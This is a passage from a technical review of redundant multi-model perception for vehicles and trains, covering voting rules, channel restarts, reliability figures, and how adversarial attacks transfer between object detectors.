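Cer_OD ≤ reliability ≤ Cov_OD

Voting cannot correct an error that all channels share, and a reasonable voting rule keeps every detection that all channels get right. Reliability here means the share of O that the merged system handles correctly. It differs from mAP, which can lie below both limits. For example, Nagao and Machida report a Cer_OD of 0.700 but a consensus mAP of 0.560 with three models.

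A useless channel can raise Cov_OD. If the example gains a third channel that finds none of the three objects and reports seven false boxes, O grows to ten members. The dog is still the only one that all channels get wrong, so Cov_OD rises from 0.67 to 0.9. The upper limit remains valid, because an ideal vote would discard the seven false boxes, but an actual voter has no labels showing which boxes are false. Cer_OD falls to zero, so the two measures need to be read together.

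### Five models and five cameras

Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras at the front of a simulated car, one in the centre and the others 0.3 and 0.6 metres to either side. Each took 2,000 images. For input diversity, they ran the small detector YOLOv8n on up to five camera views. For model diversity, they ran up to five detectors on the centre view, starting with YOLOv8n (mAP 0.522) and adding RT-DETR (0.530), RetinaNet (0.588), FCOS (0.570) and SSD (0.427) in that order.

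| Channels | Cov_OD | Cer_OD | mAP, affirmative | mAP, consensus | mAP, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n, centre camera | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 models | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.521 |
| 3 models | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.481 |
| 4 models | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.493 |
| 5 models | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.410 |
| 2 cameras | 0.845 | 0.765 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.332 |
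| 3 cameras | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| 4 cameras | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.406 | 0.394 | 0.308 |
| 5 cameras | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.387 | 0.374 | 0.308 |

With three models, at least one channel is correct on 93 percent of O on average, yet the consensus mAP of 0.560 is below RetinaNet's 0.588. Voting loses most of the potential gain. Four models reach 0.609, which is 0.021 above RetinaNet alone, but this requires running four networks instead of one.

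The definition of consensus probably contributes to that gain. "Half or more" means two boxes must agree whether there are three channels or four, so the fourth model, FCOS, adds votes without making agreement harder to reach. Adding a fifth channel, SSD, raises the requirement to three boxes, and SSD is the weakest model of the set. Nagao and Machida do not report the result for four models when three must agree. The two-box rule also weakens security, because an attacker can create a false detection by fooling two of the four channels.

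Adding cameras lowered mAP under every rule. Under consensus, it fell from 0.522 with one camera to 0.374 with five. The main reason is probably that objects appear in different positions in each view. Nagao and Machida score every view against the objects' positions in the centre view, and they describe no step that shifts the side cameras' boxes to match. On its own, YOLOv8n scored 0.394 and 0.385 on the views from 0.3 metres to either side, and 0.206 and 0.243 on those from 0.6 metres.

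If two cameras point in the same direction, an object seen from the front shifts between their images by a fraction of its width. At any distance, that fraction is the gap between the cameras divided by the object's real width. For a car 1.8 metres wide and cameras 0.6 metres apart, the shift is one third of the car's width, so even two perfect boxes have an IoU of 0.5. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the boxes do not overlap at all. With the cameras 0.3 metres apart, the pedestrian's boxes have an IoU of 0.25, which is still too low to match.

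The experiment therefore shows the harm from merging views without correcting for camera position, but provides little evidence about whether several cameras are useful. Making that correction requires estimating each object's distance. The rise in Cov_OD from 0.806 to 0.903 is also hard to interpret, because displaced boxes that count as false in only one view can increase Cov_OD.

### Every pair and triple of seven models

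Nagao and Machida then added YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n and tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of the seven models on the centre view. Combinations of different architectures generally covered more errors. The triple with the highest Cov_OD, RT-DETR with FCOS and SSD, reached 0.947, compared with 0.869 for the three YOLO models. The YOLO triple also had a lower mAP than YOLOv8n alone under every rule.

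Detectors from different model families do not necessarily make different errors. SSD and YOLOv5n had the lowest Cov_OD of any pair, at 0.842, and adding YOLOv8n gave the lowest of any triple, at 0.863. Both groups scored below the YOLO-only groups of the same size.

Greater coverage did not reliably produce better detection. Under consensus, none of the 35 triples matched RetinaNet alone. The best, RT-DETR with RetinaNet and FCOS, scored 0.571. Under the affirmative rule, one triple scored 0.593, slightly better than RetinaNet, and the best pairs scored 0.591. Across the triples, Cov_OD correlated with mAP at 0.72 under the affirmative rule and 0.61 under consensus. Cer_OD had almost no correlation with mAP under either of these rules, but correlated at 0.47 under unanimity.

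From these results, Nagao and Machida recommend the affirmative or consensus rule when Cov_OD is high and unanimity when Cer_OD is high. To extend a pair, they suggest adding a model that has a low Cer_OD with both existing ones. In their example, adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD gives a Cov_OD of 0.947, only slightly more than the 0.941 from adding YOLOv11n. A low Cer_OD can also mean that the new model is often wrong, so a designer should check the new model's individual accuracy too.

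Nagao and Machida did not test weighted boxes fusion, which might lose less of the coverage. Evidence from real road images suggests that it brings a small gain. In *Benchmarking Established and Recent Object Detectors for Road Scene Detection*, Bernotas (2026) used it to merge all ten pairs of five detectors. The best pair scored an mAP of 0.308, against 0.299 for the best single detector. That pair took 26.88 milliseconds per image, while the fastest single detector took 3.45. Nagao and Machida report no running times, but Alpizar Santana and colleagues found that when one computer runs all the detectors, time grows almost in proportion to their number, from 0.137 seconds per image for one to 0.527 for four.

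### What attacked images could add

Nagao and Machida tested no adversarial inputs, but their measures could help to evaluate an attack if researchers computed them on clean and attacked versions of the same scenes. A fall in Cov_OD would mean that the attack had caused errors common to all channels, which voting cannot correct. If only Cer_OD fell, at least one channel would still be right, and the outcome would depend on the merging rule.

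Cov_OD alone would miss some successful attacks. If an attack hides a pedestrian from two of three channels, Cov_OD does not change, but a consensus vote discards the pedestrian. False objects that appear in only one channel would raise Cov_OD, as the seven false boxes did. An evaluation would therefore need to count missed and false objects separately and record how many channels made each error.

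The channels can also disagree when there is no attack. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on stop signs in CARLA and measured how much their confidences differed. They tested vandalised and partly covered signs, but no attacks optimised against the networks. Fog and a low sun affected the detectors most. A voter that treats every disagreement as an attack would therefore raise false alarms in these conditions.

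## Two channels or three, and restarting compromised ones

Nagao and Machida merged detectors that were all working properly, but a channel can also deteriorate while the vehicle is driving, for instance when radiation flips a bit in memory or an intruder exploits a flaw in the software that runs the network. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) calculated how reliable one, two and three channels are under such conditions, and whether regular restarts help. They found two channels more reliable than three, but only because the voter is allowed to give no output when two channels disagree.

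### Three states and three voting rules

Each channel is healthy, compromised or non-functional. A healthy channel makes errors at its usual rate. A compromised one still produces output but makes errors more often, and a non-functional one no longer produces output.

The voting rule depends on how many channels still produce output. With three, the voter needs two matching outputs. With two, it needs both to match and skips the decision if they differ. With one, it accepts that channel's output. The last rule keeps the vehicle running, but an attacker who crashes two channels and compromises the third controls the voter's output until a restart finishes.

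Wen and colleagues call restarting "rejuvenation". The system always restarts a channel that has stopped responding, which takes about half a second. In some configurations it also restarts one randomly chosen channel every 300 seconds, because a compromised channel may seem healthy. The calculation assumes that the voter and restart mechanism never fail and that nobody attacks them.

### The share of errors two channels have in common

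To obtain realistic error rates, Wen and colleagues trained three classifiers, AlexNet, LeNet and ResNet50, on the GTSRB dataset of German traffic signs. The healthy networks had an average error rate, p, of 0.0629 on the 12,630 test images. For each pair of networks, they divided the number of images both got wrong by the number the less accurate network got wrong. The average of this ratio over the three pairs, α, was 0.370. If the networks failed independently, α would roughly equal p, so their errors coincided about six times as often as independence predicts.

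Suppose that when one channel errs, any given second channel errs with probability α, and that when two err, the third also errs with probability α. All three then fail together with probability α²p. Each of the three possible pairs fails without the third channel with probability αp(1 − α). The vote of three therefore fails with probability

F = 3αp(1 − α) + α²p

When α equals p, this is the formula for independent failures, and when α is 1, a vote of three is no better than one channel. The right-hand side equals αp(3 − 2α), which is smaller than p only if α is below one half. With the measured values, F is 0.0526, so voting prevents only about one in six of a single channel's errors. If failures were independent, F would be 0.0114.

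### Why two channels come out ahead

Wen and colleagues combined the error rates with a model of how often channels become compromised, stop and restart. They report these average reliabilities:

| Channels | Without regular restarts | With regular restarts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| Two | 0.944 | 0.967 |
| Three | 0.903 | 0.953 |

Reliability here is the probability that the system "does not output errors", as Machida (2025) puts it in a talk on this line of work. A skipped decision therefore counts as a success. Two healthy channels produce an error only when both are wrong, which happens with probability αp, or 0.023. The values of p and α also determine how often each arrangement of healthy channels gives no answer:

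| Healthy channels and rule | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.7 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Two, both must agree | 89.7 | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| Three, majority | 94.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Three, all must agree | 87.3 | 0.9 | 11.9 |

In these figures, any two wrong answers count as matching. With 43 sign classes, two wrong networks sometimes give different answers, so the true share of wrong outputs is somewhat lower and the share of missing outputs somewhat higher.

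If a missing answer counts as a failure, two channels do worse than one. Three channels make fewer errors than two if they can abstain as freely. The advantage of two channels therefore comes from the voting rule.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not hold where skipping an output is unsafe. Skipping is fairly harmless if the channels agree again on the next image, which is likely after a momentary fault. But an adversarial patch on a road sign stays in view as the car approaches, so the channels may disagree on several images in a row. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres a second during that time. Wen and colleagues mention that safety-critical systems usually limit the number of consecutive skips, but a designer must still decide what the vehicle does at that limit.

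For some functions, the voter can choose the safer answer instead of abstaining. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes two independent channels for driverless freight trains and a voter that decides "to the safe side". The voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and uses the shorter distance if the two channels report different ones. This is the affirmative rule for merging boxes, so one channel fooled into reporting an obstacle is enough to stop the train.

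### An error in the function for three channels

The reliability that Wen and colleagues report for three healthy channels, 0.9886, does not follow from the formula for F, which gives 0.947. They calculated it with a slightly different function, in which a bracket is in the wrong place:

[3αp(1 − α) + α²]p

This multiplies the first term by p twice. The resulting error rate is 0.0114, which happens to be almost exactly what three independent channels would achieve. The same mistake affects the value for three compromised channels, whose average error rate is 0.240:

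| State of the three channels | Reported reliability | Reliability from the formula for F |
|---|---|---|
| Three healthy | 0.989 | 0.947 |
| Two healthy, one compromised | 0.882 | not affected |
| One healthy, two compromised | 0.816 | not affected |
| Three compromised | 0.927 | 0.799 |

By the reported figures, compromising the last healthy channel would raise reliability from 0.816 to 0.927. Three compromised channels would also be more reliable than two compromised channels with the third stopped (0.911), even though two channels can abstain and three take a majority vote. With the corrected values, reliability falls as each channel is compromised.

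Without regular restarts, the model spends about a quarter of the time in each of these four states. Correcting the two values lowers the average for three channels from 0.903 to 0.861, barely above the 0.848 for one channel. With regular restarts, the average falls from 0.953 to about 0.92, about the same as for one restarted channel. These averages are approximate because the functions for mixed states do not reduce to the formula for F when healthy and compromised channels are equally accurate.

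After the correction, two channels still beat three, by a wider margin, and restarts still help for every number of channels, but three channels no longer clearly beat one. Wen and colleagues also report that two channels without regular restarts overtake three with them only when p exceeds 0.13. With the correction, two channels without regular restarts are already ahead at the measured p of 0.063.

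In the published results, the reliability of three channels without regular restarts at first falls as attackers need more time to compromise a channel. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the long time that channels spend compromised, but the inflated value for three compromised channels is enough to cause it. With the corrected values, reliability always rises as attackers take longer.

### Altered weights and altered images

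Wen and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the threats they consider but did not test any. To compromise a classifier, they replaced one randomly chosen weight in its first layer with a random value between −10 and 30. This change resembles a memory fault or tampering by an intruder. They chose the random seeds so that the three damaged networks would be about equally accurate, at 75 to 77 percent.

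An adversarial image leaves the weights intact and can reach all channels at once, but in the model channels become compromised one after another, every 1,523 seconds on average. This figure comes from an estimate of the time between failures in autonomous vehicles, not from observed attacks.

Wen and colleagues measured α with healthy networks on clean images, so their value also does not apply to an attack. If an adversarial image fools every channel in the same way, α is 1, so extra channels do not lower the error rate and the voter never abstains.

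Restarting a network does not remove its weakness to a patch, because the restart loads the same weights and the patch fools the network again on the next image. Wen and colleagues say that restarts work against certain faults and attacks, such as flipped bits and flaws in machine learning software, and suggest loading a different model at each restart to make the system harder to attack. This could help against a patch that does not transfer to the new model. A defence called AdROD replaces the detector at every frame.

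### Driving with compromised detectors

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), the same four researchers had already tested two and three channels in the CARLA driving simulator, where a missing output can affect how the car drives. They used three sizes of the detector YOLOv5 and damaged them by changing random weights. The voter matched two detections if they had the same label and an IoU above 0.8. If the detectors did not agree, the car kept its current speed and steering.

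Each configuration drove the same route ten times. No system with only healthy detectors had a collision. The others had these results:

| Detectors | Runs with a collision | Share of frames in collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, compromised | 9 of 10 | 71–77 |
| Two, one compromised | 6 or 7 of 10 | 55–63 |
| Two, both compromised | 9 of 10 | 81 |
| Three, one compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Three, two compromised | 5 or 7 of 10 | 29–33 |
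| Three, all compromised | 8 of 10 | 57 |

Where the table gives two values or a range, the researchers tested several combinations of detectors. Three channels with one compromised had no collisions in a total of 20 runs across two combinations. This small sample is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent.

Two channels did far worse than three here, although the later calculation ranks two above three. Each run started with the car already moving and close to the vehicle ahead. When the healthy and the compromised detector disagreed, the voter gave no output and the car drove on at the same speed. With one of two detectors compromised, the first collision came at around frame 65 on average, compared with frames 89 to 119 for a compromised detector running alone. Abstaining was at least as dangerous on this road as trusting a damaged detector, because the researchers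 had not made the car brake when the voter abstained.

In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested restarts in the same simulator, with three YOLOv5 detectors on eight routes. They drove each route five times with regular restarts and five times without. Each run lasted only about 30 seconds, so they shortened the average time before a detector became compromised to 8 seconds and restarted one detector every 3 seconds.

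Without regular restarts, 33 of 40 runs had a collision, and the car was in collision for 34 percent of frames on average. With regular restarts, none of the 40 runs had a collision. On one route, Wen and colleagues also tried longer restart intervals of 5, 7 and 9 seconds, which led to collisions in one, two and three of five runs, respectively.

The restart mechanism chose a compromised detector with a probability of two thirds, whereas a random choice would find a single compromised detector among three only a third of the time. To do as well, a real system would need some way to tell which detectors were compromised, which it might not have. Wen and colleagues did not test one or two detectors with regular restarts, so the experiment shows the value of restarting but not how much the extra channels contribute.

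Neither driving study measured computing time or energy use. The three detectors also belong to the same family, and *AdvSerial* reports that adversarial patches transfer best within a family. The random weight changes in these experiments damage each detector separately, so one patch could plausibly compromise two or three detectors more easily than the results suggest.

### Safety against availability

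A system that abstains more often makes fewer errors but is available less of the time. Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on the GTSRB test images in *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*. Instead of voting, their system uses a neural network as a gate to predict whether the first model will classify the image correctly. If the gate's confidence is too low, the image goes to a second gate and model, and then to a third if needed. If confidence is too low at all three gates, the system rejects the image and hands control to an external safety measure, such as slowing down.

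| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Three models, always answering | 67.3 | 32.7 | 0 |
| Three models, allowed to reject | 64.1 | 7.9 | 28.0 |

Adding two models raised accuracy by less than five percentage points when the system had to classify every image. Letting it reject images cut errors by three quarters. Most rejections were justified, since the third model would have misclassified 3,121 of the 3,533 rejected images. However, the networks were small and inaccurate, and a car that failed to read more than a quarter of the signs would need its fallback very often. Only one model decides each answer, so an attacker who fools the first gate and the first model can ignore the other two. Aldomà and colleagues did not test any attacks.

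A train can usually slow down or stop when its perception is uncertain, so abstention is easier to accept. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three different networks that mark the pixels belonging to the train's own track. A pixel counts as track if at least two networks mark it. This vote matched the true track better than the best single network on 32 percent of 2,328 test images, and it was worse than the worst network on only 13 images.

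The system also calculates a confidence score for each image by multiplying the confidence of the combined prediction by the average IoU between the three pairs of predictions, so disagreement lowers the score. If the score falls below a threshold, the train slows down or stops. Including agreement in the score is useful because a single network can be wrong with high confidence. In one dark tunnel, for example, a network detected no track and gave a confidence of 1.0.

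The researchers set the threshold at 0.56, where the curves for average prediction quality and availability cross, and call this the best compromise. But the two curves measure different things, so their crossing point has no particular meaning for safety. Raising the threshold improved quality only slightly, while availability fell rapidly above 0.8. Choosing a threshold properly would require knowing how often dangerous errors remain at each level, which the researchers note IoU does not measure.

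The score also determines what an attacker could achieve, although the experiment included no attacks. If an adversarial input makes one network miss the track completely, two of the three pairwise IoUs are 0, so the average is at most one third even when the other two networks agree perfectly. The train then slows down or stops although the vote has found the track correctly, so an attacker could disrupt traffic by fooling just one network. If an attack makes all three networks mark the same wrong track, the average IoU is 1 and the score gives no warning.

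*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes an alternative to stopping when a channel is unreliable. In its design for automated vehicles, several different perception models run at once. The system combines only the outputs that pass validation, and a separate fallback perception path is available when a monitor detects an unfamiliar scene. The monitor also records these scenes so that engineers can retrain the models on them. Unlike a restart, retraining changes the weights, so it could make the models less vulnerable to a particular patch, but only if the monitor detects the patch.

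## Whether one attack fools detectors of different designs

Model diversity protects a vote only if an input that fools one channel usually fails against the others. Measurements from 2023 to 2026 differ in how often this happens. The rate depends on the attack, the detectors' backbones and how many of the channels the attacker knows.

### Why attacks transfer

*AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that one attack can fool networks of quite different design by exploiting non-robust features. These are patterns in photographs that help a network predict the right label but that a small change to the pixels can destroy or imitate. They belong to the data, so networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same ones. A second, geometric explanation is that networks trained for the same task draw the boundaries between classes in similar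 places, so a change that pushes an image across one network's boundary often pushes it across another's.

A perturbation computed on a single network also exploits peculiarities that other networks lack, which makes it less effective against them. Attackers get round this by optimising against several networks at once, but the computation required grows in proportion to the number of networks. According to earlier work that Pandey and colleagues cite, such attacks transfer better the more the source networks differ in architecture and training. A set of very different detectors would therefore also help an attacker who obtained it to prepare an attack.

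Training one of the redundant models on attacked images makes it harder to fool, but can similarly make attacks crafted on it more effective against the others. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 image classifiers, both convolutional and transformer-based, and finds that perturbations crafted on those trained with attacked images transfer better to other networks.

### A team chosen for diversity

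Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, tested how well a deliberately mixed team of detectors withstands an attack on one member. They choose the team by a measure called focal diversity. It takes one detector, collects the objects that this detector gets wrong on a validation set, and checks how the whole team does on them. Let p(1) be the probability that a randomly chosen member fails on such an object, and p(2) the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail. The score is

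1 − p(2)/p(1)

Suppose that of the objects detector A misses, 50 percent are found by both other detectors, 30 percent by only one and 20 percent by neither. Then p(1) is 0.57, p(2) is 0.30 and the score is 0.47. The score ranges from 0, when the detectors always fail together, to 1, when they never do. The calculation is repeated for the objects each of the other detectors misses, and the scores are normalised and then averaged.

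On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, a diverse trio reached an mAP of 0.536, compared with 0.515 for three versions of one detector, EfficientDet, and 0.522 for the best single model. The trio also slightly outperformed all six available models together, which scored 0.532, with half as many models. But focal diversity counts ordinary errors on clean images, so it does not measure whether attacks transfer between models. A team could score well on it and still share weaknesses that only an attacker would find.

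Wu and colleagues ran their attack experiments on Pascal VOC with SSD, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Under the consensus rule, the voter accepts a detection only if at least half of the models produce a matching box, and it averages the matching boxes, weighted by confidence.

They also added a network trained for a different task, semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. To let it vote, they turned each connected region of one class into a box, discarded very small regions and used the average confidence of the region's pixels as the box's confidence. On its own, this network is a poor detector, with an mAP of 0.565, probably in part because two people who overlap in the image become one region.

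The attacks, from a family called TOG, are whole-image perturbations that make objects vanish or give them wrong labels. The attacker has full access to one detector and no access to the rest of the team. With SSD as the victim, the results on 500 images were:

| System | Clean mAP | Vanishing attack, ε = 8/255 | Mislabelling attack, ε = 8/255 | Mislabelling attack, ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
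| SSD alone | 0.731 | 0.312 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Three detectors | 0.860 | 0.676 | 0.659 | 0.587 |
| Four detectors | 0.847 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Three detectors and segmentation | 0.862 | 0.708 | 0.718 | 0.667 |

Wu and colleagues report that the last team outperforms the victim by up to 101 times. That ratio is large mainly because the victim's score is almost zero. The team lost 0.14 to 0.20 of its mAP even though the attacker targeted only one of its four members.

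As in Nagao and Machida's experiment, some of the gain from a fourth model comes from the voting rule, which requires two boxes whether there are three models or four. Under the same rule, however, adding the segmentation network helped more than adding a fourth detector, which suggests that using a model trained for a different task also helps.

The rule also explains why the score of a team of only SSD and YOLOv3 fell from 0.842 to 0.400 under the mislabelling attack, which Wu and colleagues attribute to low diversity. With two models, a box from one model already has half the votes, so every false label from SSD is kept.

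The three-detector team's loss also depended on which detector the attack targeted. The team lost about 0.19 of its mAP when the target was SSD, 0.10 when it was YOLOv3 and 0.04 when it was Faster R-CNN, so an attacker free to choose would target SSD. YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN without SSD scored 0.853 on clean images, but the experiment did not test this pair on attacked images, so it is unclear whether keeping the compromised detector in the vote helped at all. The results also don't include running times.

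These results all depend on an attack that transfers poorly. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tested TOG on two implementations of the same detector, YOLOv3. The general version of the attack cut mAP from 0.787 to 0.019 on the implementation it was made for, but only from 0.758 to 0.595 on the other. Since the attack loses most of its effect even between implementations of the same architecture, its failure against a different architecture is weak evidence that the change of architecture stopped it.

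### Convolutional and transformer detectors

Convolutional networks build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers can relate distant parts of an image from the early layers on, so designers might expect one of each to make a good pair. Winter and colleagues tested this with recent attacks on seven detectors, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a similar comparison of eleven models on driving scenes. The table shows the share of clean mAP that each target model lost to an attack made against another model. The first seven rows use OSFD, which distorts the internal features representing objects, and the last three use PGD.

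| Source model (backbone) | Target model (backbone) | Clean mAP of target | Loss (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.793 | 90.7 | Winter and colleagues |
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | DETR (ResNet-50) | 0.803 | 89.5 | Winter and colleagues |
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | DINO (Swin-L) | 0.896 | 27.3 | Winter and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | DETR (ResNet-50) | 0.803 | 93.4 | Winter and colleagues |
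| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | DINO (Swin-L) | 0.896 | 15.4 | Winter and colleagues |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 0.758 | 67.3 | Winter and colleagues |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | DINO (Swin-L) | 0.896 | 40.2 | Winter and colleagues |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 0.287 | 92 | *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) | 0.318 | 47 | *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* |
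| Faster R-CNN (Swin-T) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.302 | 39 | *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* |

DarkNet and ResNet are convolutional backbones, and Swin is a family of transformer backbones. Only DINO resisted the attacks, so the results of Winter and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. DETR, a transformer detector on a convolutional backbone, collapsed like the others, and Mask R-CNN with the small Swin-T backbone lost 85.5 percent to the attack made on YOLOv3. DINO is a later transformer detector with the largest Swin backbone and the highest clean accuracy of the seven. The attack that hurt it most was made on the only source model with a Swin backbone.

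DINO's robustness does not seem to come from its own design. Pandey and colleagues attacked a version of DINO built on ResNet-50, using perturbations made on convolutional detectors, and its mAP fell to 0.054. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clean score of 0.492 for a model of this kind. It also lists earlier attacks prepared on Faster R-CNN, and the strongest left DETR with ResNet-50 at 0.127 but a Swin detector at 0.423. A designer who wants channels that fail separately should therefore probably vary the backbone first, because two different detectors built on the same ResNet-50 are close to one channel for an attacker.

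Low transfer can also reflect a weak attack. Winter and colleagues tested YOLOX, a modern convolutional detector, against attacks built on YOLOv3 or on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN together. Two of these attacks reduced its performance by only 11 and 12 percent, but the OSFD attack built on YOLOv3 reduced it by 84 percent. An engineer who had tested only the two weaker attacks would have mistaken YOLOX for a good second channel.

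The same caution applies to DINO. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that researchers designed most existing attacks for convolutional detectors, and proposes one that targets the attention mechanism of transformers. Transformers are not generally immune. The attack by Yahn and colleagues cut a Swin-L detector's score from 0.568 to 0.073 and the convolutional SSD's from 0.761 to 0.005. But it computes a new perturbation for each victim detector, so these results are not evidence that perturbations transfer between detectors. The attack is also fragile, since DETR's mAP recovered from 0.132 to 0.666 when Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions.

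Winter and colleagues did not test patches, which are the likelier threat on a road. *AdvSerial* gives success rates for patches against pedestrian detectors. Patches made on YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN in 4 to 30 percent of cases and D-DETR, a transformer detector, in 16 to 62 percent. Patches made on D-DETR fooled YOLO models in about 74 percent of cases. The transformer was therefore easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, and patches made on it transferred much better than those made on YOLO models. In a team of one transformer and two YOLO models, a patch made on the transformer would often fool a majority of the models. *Vision Transformers* (2025) likewise reports that patches made for convolutional detectors also fool transformer classifiers, and mentions systems that combine both architectures as a particular concern.

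### Attacking all the channels at once

An attacker with access to the models in every channel can attack them jointly, without relying on an attack on one model to transfer to the others. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a test on two models with different backbones, the detector RetinaNet and the segmentation model Mask R-CNN. Attacking only RetinaNet lowered Mask R-CNN's mAP from 0.198 to 0.071, and attacking only Mask R-CNN lowered RetinaNet's from 0.298 to 0.182. A joint attack of the same kind reduced the two models' scores to 0.001 and 0.004.

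Wu and colleagues offer a theorem about how much diversity can help in this situation. A network's gradient is the direction in pixel space in which a small change raises its error fastest. Let σ be the typical size of the gradients, N the number of networks and ρ the correlation between any two gradients, assumed equal for all pairs. The largest rise in the team's average error that a small perturbation can cause is then proportional to

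σ √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N)

For three networks this is σ when the gradients are identical, 0.82σ when ρ is 0.5 and 0.58σ when they are uncorrelated. The experiments do not test the theorem, because it assumes an attacker who maximises the error of the whole team, and the attacker in the experiments knew only one member.

A majority vote is easier to defeat than the average error suggests, because two wrong channels out of three are enough. If two gradients of equal size are at right angles, the best joint direction is at 45 degrees to each and raises each error at 71 percent of the maximum rate, so the attacker needs a perturbation 1.4 times as large as for one network. Three gradients can be at most 120 degrees apart from each other. Even then, the attacker can choose two of them and raise both errors at half the maximum rate, so ideal gradient diversity at most doubles the perturbation needed.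 These figures are rough, because they hold only for small changes, over which a network behaves almost linearly.

Some researchers train networks to have diverse gradients. Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, describe several such methods for image classifiers, including a gradient alignment loss by Kariyappa and Qureshi. A simple loss function of this type is

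L = mean of Jᵢ + λ × mean of cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here Jᵢ is the ordinary classification error of network i on a training image, rᵢ is the gradient of that error with respect to the pixels, and the second mean is over all pairs of networks. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training all the networks together to minimise L keeps them accurate while making their gradients point in different directions. Increasing the constant λ makes the networks more diverse but puts less weight on clean accuracy. The penalty adds computation only during training.

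Another method, by Pang and colleagues, trains the networks to agree on the right class but spread their remaining probability over different wrong ones. An attack that fools two of them is then less likely to produce the same wrong label in both, so the voter is more likely to detect a disagreement. This would not help a detector against a hiding attack, because the fooled channels would all miss the object and so agree.

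Alam and colleagues leave one classifier unchanged and train a second on images cut into blocks and shuffled, so that the second cannot rely on the same spatial patterns. Discouraging a network from using the most informative features probably makes it somewhat less accurate, and whenever the second classifier alone misclassifies a clean image, the disagreement raises a false alarm.

Such ensembles have performed poorly against informed attackers. Alam and colleagues report that earlier ensemble defences either failed against stronger attackers or were not fully evaluated, and that in one study an attack evaded a whole ensemble of weak defences by targeting all its members at once. They also cite a result that points to a different approach: two networks trained jointly on attacks against the pair held up better than two trained separately on attacks.

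In at least one case, hardening a detector made it less accurate on clean images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* applied a method called RobustDet to Faster R-CNN. Its mAP under attack rose from 0.002 to 0.062, but its clean mAP fell from 0.302 to 0.198.

### Disagreement between tasks as an alarm

If voting among the channels cannot correct the effect of an attack, their disagreement may still reveal it. Many driving systems already run several vision tasks on the same image, such as finding objects, labelling pixels and estimating distance, so comparing the results takes little extra computation.

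*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) detects attacks by comparing edges in the photograph, the segmentation map and the depth map. At the outline of a parked car, for example, brightness, class and distance should all change abruptly. The system measures the structural similarity of each pair of edge images and raises an alarm if two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds. The thresholds allow false alarms on 5 percent of clean images.

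The alarm detected strong attacks far more often than weak ones. Attack strength is the typical change per pixel, apparently in brightness levels out of 255. On the KITTI driving dataset, the alarm caught 96 percent of images under a PGD attack of strength 16, 71 percent at strength 8, 31 percent at strength 4 and 6 percent at strength 1, which is barely above the false alarm rate. On the Cityscapes dataset, it caught 85 percent at strength 4. Ordinary random noise of strength 8 also triggered the alarm on 96 percent of KITTI images, so an alarm indicates unreliable perception but not necessarily an attack.

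Klingner and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards matching edges, to make the alarm more sensitive. This change raised the average detection rate on KITTI from 53 to 59 percent without reducing segmentation accuracy. The whole system processes 20 images per second, so a 5 percent false alarm rate means one false alarm every second on average. A car would therefore need to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

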